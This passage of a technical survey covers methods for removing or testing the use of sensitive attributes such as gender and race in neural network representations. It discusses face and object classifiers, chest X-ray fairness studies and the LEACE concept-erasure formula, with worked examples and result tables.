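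Most men in the thousand faces are old, so the layer for men would learn to start with a score of 1.39 in favor of "old", then add 1.10 for wrinkles or subtract 1.10 for their absence. The layer for women would start at −1.39 and treat wrinkles the same way. When the model adds the two layers' scores, the starting scores cancel and only wrinkles affect the result. If the model used only the layer for the person's own gender, it would label every man old and every woman young.

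The team compared this method with adversarial removal, using Alvi and colleagues' confusion loss. In the first test, networks had to recognize ten kinds of object. Five kinds appeared mostly in color during training and five mostly in gray, while the test images were balanced. For the second test, they measured how well a model ranked faces with an attribute, such as smiling, above faces without it. This test covered 34 attributes in CelebA, with men and women weighted equally.

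| Method | Objects: accuracy (%) | CelebA: ranking score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Adversarial removal | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| Repeating rare examples | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Separate last layers | 92.0 | 76.3 |

Adversarial removal did worse than no treatment in both tests. It also didn't remove the attribute completely. A new probe could still tell color from gray with 78% accuracy, compared with 99% before. The researchers suspect that hiding the attribute also blurs the boundaries between the classes. Their example is a loan application that lists the job "nurse", which suggests that the applicant is a woman but is also relevant to the loan.

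Separate layers helped most where the skew was greatest, including on every attribute for which one gender made up more than 80% of the positive examples. With less skew, the harm from training each layer on fewer examples could outweigh the benefit. Repeating rare examples worked even better on CelebA. But in a version of the object test with very different image sources, it did slightly worse than ordinary training because the network overfitted the few repeated pictures. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that many such methods become much less effective when training data are scarce.

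### Thirteen methods compared

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 methods, each run ten times on the same kind of network. One of its measures is the equalized-odds gap. For hair color, this is the difference between the shares of men and women that the model labels blond, either among blond people or among everyone else, whichever difference is larger. The table gives this gap in percentage points for six of the methods. The first column is the CelebA hair test, the next two are tests of predicting gender in another set of faces with age or race as the sensitive attribute, and the last is the test with color and gray objects.

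| Method | Hair color (gender) | Gender (age) | Gender (race) | Objects (color) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling groups | 4.8 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer for fairness | 12.7 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Separate last layers | 20.7 | 81.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reducing mutual information (FLAC) | 16.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Adversarial removal | 49.5 | 86.3 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Altering input images to hide the attribute | 52.4 | 73.4 | 16.6 | 8.2 |

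Adversarial removal also had the lowest accuracy of the six methods that change how a network is trained. The researchers concluded that simply removing a sensitive attribute from the encoding may not be an effective way to make a model fairer.

That conclusion fits adversarial training better than it fits removal in general. FLAC also reduces the information about the attribute in h, and it had the third-smallest gap of all 13 methods on hair color. The fairness results don't include an untreated model either, so they rank the methods but don't show how much each one helped. The rankings also change between tests, with separate last layers the best method in two columns and among the worst in another. Subsampling was the most consistent. Fine-tuning the last layer did fairly well throughout but lowered accuracy considerably.

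### When group labels are missing

All the stronger methods require gender labels for at least some people. Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even without these labels, on held-out data as skewed as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and found that the benefit mostly disappears under controlled conditions. They varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its data was better balanced than the original training data. Worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a whole network trained on data with the better balance.

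The earlier gains on Waterbirds came from a held-out set that was better balanced than the training set. On CelebA, the original network was weak because its training repeated examples of the rarer class, which works badly on that dataset.

Another method, automatic feature reweighting, uses the original model's mistakes in place of group labels. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

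c × exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label, c is one divided by the size of the example's class, and γ sets the strength of the effect. The best model for the thousand faces gives the correct label a probability of 92% for an old man with wrinkles and 8% for an old woman without them, so her weight is much larger. With γ = 2, the total weight of the old men falls from four times that of the old women to one and a half times.

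This balances the groups only roughly. It also gives extra weight to old men without wrinkles, so the real cue looks less reliable than it is. Someone still has to choose γ. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods of this kind use some group-labeled data for such choices.

### When the encoder mixes or loses features

A new last layer can ignore gender only if h keeps it reasonably separate from the real features. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that a common design for image networks prevents this separation. The network's last convolutional layer produces maps that show where each feature appears in the picture, and the encoder averages each map into one number in h. If the same map responds to wrinkles around the eyes and to a beard, its average mixes age with gender, and the last layer cannot keep one without the other.

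They tested this on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and an object in the other. The task was to recognize the object, but the digit was correlated with it in the training data. To measure reliance on the object, they swapped each half for one from another picture and compared how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total effect after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer on balanced data. Replacing the plain average over positions with a weighted one, and learning the weights from balanced data, raised the object's share to 95.2%, compared with 95.6% in a network that had never seen the association. Faces may be harder, because the same patch of skin can show both age and gender, and weighting by position can't separate cues that overlap.

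The encoder may also drop useful features before they reach h. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky therefore trained the new classifier on features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024).

How much an encoder retains depends partly on its pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining the last layer brought worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%. With an encoder trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, accuracy reached 88.7%. On CelebA, the network trained from scratch did better, at 85.0% compared with 73.1% for the ImageNet encoder, probably because ImageNet has many bird classes but none for hair color. An engineer who adds a last layer to a general-purpose encoder therefore can't assume that the encoder has the features the task needs.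 Most of the evidence also comes from older encoders. Hill and colleagues were still using ResNet-50 and BERT in 2025, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Why balanced data can leak and still help

These results don't contradict the earlier finding that models trained on balanced photographs still reveal gender. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it labels least accurately, and a model can score well on it and still leak gender, meaning that a probe can recover it. Suppose an age model gives every old man a 90% probability of being old and every old woman 70%. It labels all of them correctly, but a probe can tell the men from the women by their probabilities.

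Wang, Qinami and colleagues give an example without skew. They trained a network only on color pictures, so the difference between color and gray could not have helped it recognize objects. A linear probe could still tell color pictures from gray ones with 82% accuracy.

However, balancing the data doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The sentiment classifiers trained on balanced tweets still had gaps in true positive rate (TPR). A new last layer also doesn't protect privacy, because the representation h is unchanged.

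Face recognition software has no last layer to retrain when it verifies a person's identity, because it compares the representations of two photographs directly. Any gender information in h can therefore affect the result. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, studied one such system, set to wrongly match one in a million pairs of photographs of different people. It recognized 82% of matching pairs of men's photographs and 74% of women's. The researchers cite earlier work in which training on equal numbers of men and women did not close this kind of gap. They trained an extra layer to transform the frozen representations so that the output still identified people but misled several gender classifiers. This made gender harder to predict and reduced the gap between men and women, but it also lowered recognition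 accuracy.

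## 2022 to 2026: medical images, and whether an encoded attribute is used

Retraining the last layer can make a model fairer even though h still encodes gender, so fairness depends a lot on what the last layer uses from h. Researchers have debated whether models use the sensitive attributes they encode, most closely in medical imaging. Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex and often race, and a model that classifies a sick patient as healthy can delay treatment.

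### Too few women in the training set

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps, keeping the total number of images the same. They then measured each network's AUC separately for men and women. AUC is a measure of how reliably a network ranks patients with a disease above those without it.

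Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women, and those trained only on images of women did worse on men. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced data. Raising its share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve its AUC.

Each disease was equally common in the men's and women's images, so beta was zero and sex did not help a network predict disease. The harm came from having too few examples of one sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* instead varies the association between sex and disease, using photoacoustic images. Its training sets range from one in which disease is equally common in both sexes to one in which everyone with the disease is a man.

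### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can predict it very accurately. They treated race as a social category and used patients' own descriptions of themselves. Networks trained on chest X-rays identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from other collections. The researchers then tested simpler explanations:

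| Information available to the model | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no disease | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

Differences in build or disease therefore can't explain most of the result. The bone test is less conclusive, because the researchers only clipped the brightest pixels and could not check whether some bone was still visible.

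Gichoya and colleagues could not find the information about race in any one part of the image. Networks given a ninth of an X-ray usually recognized race almost as accurately as those given the whole image. Networks even recognized race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays. The team concluded that removing race from medical images might be impossible.

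In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Findings about X-rays may therefore not apply to every kind of scan.

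Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. This claim goes further than their evidence, because most of their networks had been trained to predict race, and the researchers acknowledged that their study did not establish any new disparities in diagnosis.

### A successful probe does not show use

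They had also frozen a disease-detection network and trained a probe to predict race from its representations. The probe succeeded even though race and disease were only weakly correlated. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued that this kind of result can't show whether the network uses race.

Suppose h consists of two numbers, and the last layer calls a patient sick when their sum is positive. Suppose also that the first number is the larger of the two for Black patients and the second is the larger for White patients, but the sum is no higher for either group. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first identifies race perfectly, although race has no effect on the diagnosis.

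Glocker and colleagues ran the probe on four encoders, using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. The probe's AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78 on a disease-detection network, 0.79 on one trained only on White patients, 0.78 on a network trained on ImageNet but not on medical images, and 0.67 on a network with random weights. Training on disease therefore can't explain why race was so easy to recover.

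### Resampling the test patients

They then tried three other tests, the first of which concerned the patients on whom they measured errors. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had reported that classifiers missed disease more often in under-served groups. But racial groups in these chest X-ray collections also differ in age and in how often they have each disease. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other racial groups.

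Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the original patients, allowing repeats, so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. They used CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The table gives rates in percent for two labels, "no finding" (no sign of disease) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

| Rate | Test set | CheXpert, Black | CheXpert, White | MIMIC-CXR, Black | MIMIC-CXR, White |
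|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labeled "no finding" | Original | 23 | 20 | 25 | 19 |
| | Resampled | 20 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Effusions detected | Original | 71 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| | Resampled | 72 | 78 | 80 | 85 |
| False alarms for effusion | Original | 16 | 21 | 15 | 22 |
| | Resampled | 18 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

Resampling nearly eliminated the gap for "no finding", so most of that gap came from differences between the patients tested. Age is a plausible reason, since the network tended to group younger patients with healthy ones.

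The effusion gap remained. The network detected fewer effusions in Black patients and also gave fewer false alarms, so it was giving them lower scores overall. A model that used race would do this, because effusions were rarer among Black patients in the training data (33% of images against 41% for White patients in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR). Milder effusions or labeling errors could also explain the gap.

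Models trained on one collection showed much the same gaps when tested on the other. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the test patients caused the gaps. The argument is weak for effusion, because race is associated with effusion in the same way in both training sets, so both models could have learned to use that association.

### Adding race and sex as tasks

For the second test, they trained a network to predict disease, race and sex at once, with three last layers that took the same h as input. They reasoned that if race helped to predict disease, training on race labels should improve disease detection, but accuracy stayed about the same. They pointed out that the network trained only to predict disease encoded race much less clearly, with a race-probe AUC about 0.17 lower than the three-task network's. This mattered because a network that already used race might not have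 gained anything from the labels.

For their third test, they used principal component analysis to inspect the main directions in h. This method finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In the three-task network, the first direction mainly separated men from women, the second separated disease from "no finding", and the third and fourth separated racial groups. The network encoded race and sex strongly, but mostly in directions at right angles to the one for disease.

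In the ordinary disease network, the first direction separated disease from "no finding" and showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. Along the second direction, however, Black patients differed significantly from both White and Asian patients. Patients with effusion differed significantly from those with no finding along the same direction, though more weakly. The network's output for effusion was also shifted for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warned that their plots could miss weak correlations.

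The three-task network's error rates are a stronger hint that it uses race. On MIMIC-CXR, it detected 74% of effusions in Black patients and 86% in White patients, while the ordinary network detected 79% and 84%. Making race easier to read from h thus widened the gap from 5 points to 12. On CheXpert, the gap grew only from 6 points to 8. Comparing one network of each kind can't rule out chance.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* develops this idea into a method. It uses additional training tasks to vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute, then checks whether the fairness measures change with the strength of the encoding. This is closer to an experiment than probing a finished model is, although the additional task may also change other things in h.

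### Fairness at the training hospital and elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the link between encoding and fairness on a much larger scale, with 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. For each group of patients, they measured how often the networks classified sick patients as healthy. The largest gaps, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, reached 30 percentage points.

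Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. Across five combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation ranged from 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs to 0.82 for age and "no finding". Yang and colleagues concluded that medical models use demographic shortcuts. That's plausible, but the networks also differed in their training settings. A setting that made a network encode more of everything could also have widened its gaps, even if the network didn't use the attribute.

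Removal worked well on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. Group DRO and adversarial training with gradient reversal could each close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups did worse on some measures other than the AUC. Their average precision and F1 scores were lower, and their calibration differed more between groups. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. The correlations between the gaps in error rates and the gaps in calibration ranged from −0.45 to −0.85.

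Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak.

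For example, one network trained on CheXpert wrongly declared patients healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points between men and women in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. The network had not changed, so the wider gap came from differences between the two datasets' images and patients.

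A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. On average over 42 tests at other hospitals, choosing the network whose h contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among training methods, gradient reversal had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals, although adversarial removal had done badly in the comparison of 13 methods on faces and objects. This is probably because associations with the attribute differ between hospitals, and a model with less information about the attribute is less likely to rely on an association that doesn't hold at the new hospital. These results are the best practical argument for removal in these studies, but they don't prove that any particular network used the attribute.

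### Medical foundation models

From 2023, researchers turned to foundation models, large encoders pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many diagnoses. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between sexes and between races in the features of one such model, and compared those differences with the model's accuracy for each group.

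*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. A probe on CheXzero's representations identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did barely better than guessing. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. The team suggested that this encoded demographic information might cause the gaps but did not test whether removing it would narrow them.

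Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, made that test. They took the frozen representations of six models, subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from an attribute, and retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings. Their measure of use is

use of z = AUC with the original h − AUC with z removed from h.

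| Attribute | Probe's AUC for the attribute | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The most strongly encoded attribute was practically useless for diagnosis, and a less strongly encoded one mattered most. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained 51% of the variation in how much the attribute was used. Among the two-valued attributes, adding the probe's score raised the share explained by less than one percentage point. One would expect this of a last layer trained to reduce its loss.

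Removing race also left the racial gap in AUC almost unchanged, at 0.070 compared with 0.071. But this gap was the difference between the highest and lowest AUCs among four groups, and that difference is rarely zero in a finite sample, even if a model works equally well for all four. The groups' average AUCs were much closer, between 0.752 and 0.767, so there may have been little real difference to remove.

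Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC. However, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 points. The classifiers seemed to rank patients about equally well within each race, but their scores were higher for some races than for others. An encoder with random weights showed the same pattern, so pretraining can't be its only cause.

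Equal AUCs don't show that a model ignores race, because using an attribute can shift a whole group's scores without changing the order within the group. The best classifier for the thousand faces adds 1.39 to every man's score and subtracts 1.39 from every woman's. Wrinkles alone determine the ranking within each gender, and the AUC is 0.75 for both. But the classifier labels every young man old and no young woman old, so the false positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women.

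*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that how strongly a chest X-ray model encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to a privacy leak.

### A shortcut or a sign of disease?

Removing an attribute can lower accuracy even if the model wasn't using it as a shortcut. For example, glaucoma and aging both change the optic disc, the part of the eye where the optic nerve begins, so removing age from h may take away a shortcut, such as treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or some of the real signs of glaucoma.

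Sharma designed a test to tell these apart:

1. Remove the directions for age and sex from h, retrain the disease classifier and measure the loss in AUC.
2. Pair each patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, of the same sex and within two years of the same age.
3. Train a new classifier on these pairs alone, and measure the loss from removal again.
4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients, remove the resulting directions, and average the loss over 20 shuffles.
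5. Calculate the excess loss, which is the loss in step 3 minus the average in step 4. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 20 different pairings.

Among the pairs, age and sex no longer predict disease, so using them as a shortcut can't help, and the excess should be near zero. If aging and disease share visible signs, removal should still reduce performance.

On a glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients were younger than the sick ones, removal lowered the AUC of three encoders by 0.03 to 0.09. After matching by age, no excess loss remained. For enlarged hearts, matching by age left a small excess of 0.002 to 0.008, which disappeared once Sharma matched by sex as well. Matching by age alone would have made a shortcut based on sex look like a biological effect. This is consistent with the tiny effect of sex that Kim and colleagues found, since an average over ten findings can hide one for which sex matters.

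The test could still miss shared signs of disease. When Sharma added such signs to a retinal encoder's features, the loss on unmatched patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081. The excess after matching was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma considers detectable. The evidence therefore does not fully support the conclusion that every loss came from a shortcut.

Most of these experiments also used frozen encoders, while hospitals often fine-tune theirs. When Sharma fine-tuned a retinal encoder on the age-skewed glaucoma data, its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes tracked age almost twice as strongly.

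### Evidence that would show use

The most direct test is to change only the information about z in h, keep the last layer fixed and see whether the predictions change. Kim et al. and Sharma instead retrained the classifier after each removal, which measures how useful the attribute was. A retrained classifier can compensate with other features, so performance may drop only slightly even if the original classifier relied on the attribute. Linear removal also leaves information that a more complex last layer could use. In Kim et al.'s experiment, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 after removal.

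Matched test sets compare patients who are alike in other respects, without changing the model. If a gap disappears after matching, as it did for "no finding", it can be explained without assuming that the model uses the attribute. If a gap remains, the model may be using the attribute, but the patients may also differ in ways the hospital didn't record, such as how severe each effusion was. The labels will also be wrong if doctors have systematically misdiagnosed one group. Matching also discards patients, which left only 79 pairs in Sharma's glaucoma test.

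Changes in error rates can show whether a classifier's use of the attribute harms a group. If the classifier misses less disease in that group when researchers remove the attribute, and more when they strengthen it, its use of the attribute is a good explanation for the errors. Researchers need to measure these errors at the threshold doctors would use, because the AUC within each group can stay the same while the errors change. Removal can also damage the classifier more for one group than another. When Kim and colleagues removed two heart conditions from the model's representation, the racial gap in AUC widened from 0.071 to 0.079. Removing the same number of random directions, matched in size, would help show how much of such a change is general damage, although it can't reproduce the loss of real signs of disease that are correlated with race.

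## 2023 to 2025: an exact formula for linear removal

To find out whether a model uses gender, researchers need to remove gender from h and change little else. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) often removes useful directions too, and R-LACE has to train its projection against a probe. In *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure"), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced these procedures with a formula. They proved that the formula achieves linear guardedness and that no linear edit that achieves this changes h less.

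### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues call h linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of its values at each, as with cross-entropy and squared error. The formula rests on the theorem that h is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average h.

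One half of the proof is short. Let a linear probe give each person the score b + w · h. Let μ_z be the average h in that person's group, and μ the average over everyone. For any convex loss L,

average of L(b + w · h, z) ≥ average of L(b + w · μ_z, z) = average of L(b + w · μ, z).

The first step uses Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) to replace each person's h with the group's average. The second step uses the assumption that the group averages are equal. The last expression is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same score, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess.

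The other half is that if the averages differ, some linear probe does better than guessing. Suppose a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and gives everyone the probability p of being a man, where p is the share of men. If μ_1 and μ_0 are the averages for men and women, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ_1 − μ_0).

If the averages differ, this is not zero, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

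The quantity p(1 − p)(μ_1 − μ_0) is also the covariance between h and z. Equal averages and zero covariance are therefore the same condition, and a matrix P guards gender exactly when it maps that covariance to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that three earlier methods can meet this condition: mean projection, spectral attribute removal (SAL) if it removes enough directions, and Fair PCA, a form of principal component analysis designed for fairness.

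### Whiten, project, unwhiten

The theorem determines which direction has to disappear, but many matrices would remove it. LEACE picks one in three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract the average μ from each h and multiply the result by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. The numbers in h then all have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
2. Project. In these new coordinates, find the directions that vary with z and remove them with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
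3. Unwhiten. Multiply by the inverse of W to return to the original coordinates, and add μ back.

Written as one formula, this is

h ← h − W⁻¹ Q W (h − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that step 2 removes. For a two-valued attribute there is only one. If h has directions in which it never varies, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. Engineers need gender labels to fit the formula, but not to apply it to a new face.

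Suppose an encoder represents each of the thousand faces as h = (a, g), where a is +1 for old and −1 for young, and g is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Each number has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6, the same as beta. Whitening moves an old man's representation from (1, 1) to (0.79, 0.79). The direction for gender is now (0.32, 0.95), and the representation's component along it is exactly 1. Subtracting that component leaves (0.47, −0.16), and unwhitening gives (0.4, 0). Every face ends up at (a − 0.6g, 0).

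| | Faces | h before | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | 400 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Old women | 100 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Young men | 100 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Young women | 400 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The men's average is (400 × 0.4 − 100 × 1.6) / 500 = 0, and the women's is also 0. Deleting g alone would have left the averages different, because the average of a is 0.6 for the men and −0.6 for the women, so LEACE also has to subtract the part of a that gender predicts. Men and women of the same age are still at different points, since the theorem only concerns averages over all ages.

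### Why the projection is oblique

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to a given line or plane by the shortest route. Linear guardedness determines only the direction that the projection flattens, not the line or plane on which the points land. LEACE can therefore use the line or plane that requires the least movement overall. The points usually move toward it at a slant, so the projection is oblique.

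Belrose and colleagues give a two-number example that also applies to photographs. The first number is brightness, +1 or −1, and the second is brightness plus gender, where gender is also +1 or −1 and is unrelated to brightness. The best orthogonal projection removes all information about gender by setting the second number to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE also removes all of it, but does so by replacing the second number with the first, for an average squared change of only 1.

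LEACE minimizes this average squared change among all transformations that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant. The same formula is best however one weights the numbers in h when measuring distance, because each number's replacement can be chosen separately. The best replacement is the combination of the numbers in h that is closest to the original number while being uncorrelated with z. Giving a number more weight doesn't change which combination is closest to it.

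If everyone's gender is known, a smaller change is possible. This "oracle" version subtracts from h whatever a linear regression can predict from z. Kim and colleagues removed patient attributes this way in their 2026 tests of chest X-ray models. The method is convenient for research, but using it in a deployed model would require the attribute of every new patient.

### Results on biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on frozen BERT representations of Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies with 28 occupations. They compared it with INLP and R-LACE, which they ran with between 1 and 100 directions removed. LEACE removed one direction and was the only method to bring a linear probe for gender down to chance with a small change to h, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

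| | Occupation accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 79.3 | 19.8 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 8.4 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 15.8 |

The paper's description of the second row is ambiguous, but the figures make most sense if they come from the occupation classifier trained before the removal. That classifier's tendency to recognize women better in occupations with more women also weakened. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap fell from 0.87 to 0.39.

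Refitting the classifier raised accuracy by less than a point and undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the TPR gap. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees equal averages over all the biographies, while the TPR gap compares men and women within one occupation. The new classifier probably gave more weight to other features that differ between men and women in the same occupation. Engineers who retrain the last layer after removal should measure the gap again.

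Shao and colleagues had already reported similar figures for SAL on BERT biographies, so LEACE was not a large advance on this test. Its advantage is clearer for attributes with many values and for removal inside a network.

### Removal inside a language model

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove part of speech from BERT and see how much the model relied on it. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 categories, such as noun and verb. They removed the categories from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT could still fill in missing words. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. LEACE had to remove 17 dimensions to erase the categories.

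The two methods also produced different results about where BERT uses the information. With INLP, the damage was greatest at layer 6, while with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. The INLP result is hard to trust, because removing hundreds of dimensions could damage a model whatever they contained. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) makes the same objection, reporting that INLP introduces random modifications. It proposes mean projection and LEACE for testing what information a model uses.

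Removing a property from one layer may not be enough, since later layers can recompute it from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit LEACE to the first layer, clean its representations, pass the cleaned versions to the second layer, fit LEACE again there, and continue through the last layer. They work in this order because changing one layer's output changes the input to every later layer.

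They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, fitting on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and testing on another 4.2 million. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text for four of the models, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting tokens using only how common each one is.

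| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend heavily on part of speech. SAL and LEACE both remove the property from every layer, but SAL raised the loss much more, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much part of speech matters.

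LEACE may well overestimate it too. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than token frequency alone. A model that had lost only its knowledge of nouns and verbs should still be able to use the topic of a text, so part of the drop in performance is probably general damage that builds up from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues write that concept scrubbing still needs much more validation, especially on narrower properties.

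They also ran into a side effect of oblique projection. An orthogonal projection can never make a vector longer, but an oblique one can, and in some models the vectors grew from layer to layer until the calculation failed. The remedy was to mix the two matrices, using

αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is now the LEACE projection, Q is SAL's orthogonal projection, and α is chosen so that the total variance does not increase. The mixture still guards the attribute, because both matrices turn the covariance with z into zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

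### What equal averages leave open

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the formula. As He and colleagues note, a linear probe trained to its optimum on those data will score at chance by construction, so this result does not test the method.

The guarantee can fail on new people partly because of chance differences between the men and women in the sample. With 500 of each, the average of a number in h that has nothing to do with gender will typically differ between them by about 0.06 standard deviations. LEACE can't distinguish this from a real difference. If h encodes gender strongly, correcting for the chance difference creates an opposite difference of about the same size in the wider population. A probe could combine many such small differences, so LEACE needs far more faces than there are numbers in h.

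A second limitation is that the theorem applies to loss, and not necessarily to accuracy. In the thousand faces after LEACE, all the old people are above zero and all the young people are below it, so a last layer can still classify everyone's age correctly. But 80% of the old people are men and 80% of the young people are women. A linear classifier that labels everyone above zero a man and everyone below it a woman is therefore right 80% of the time, even though the representation is perfectly guarded.

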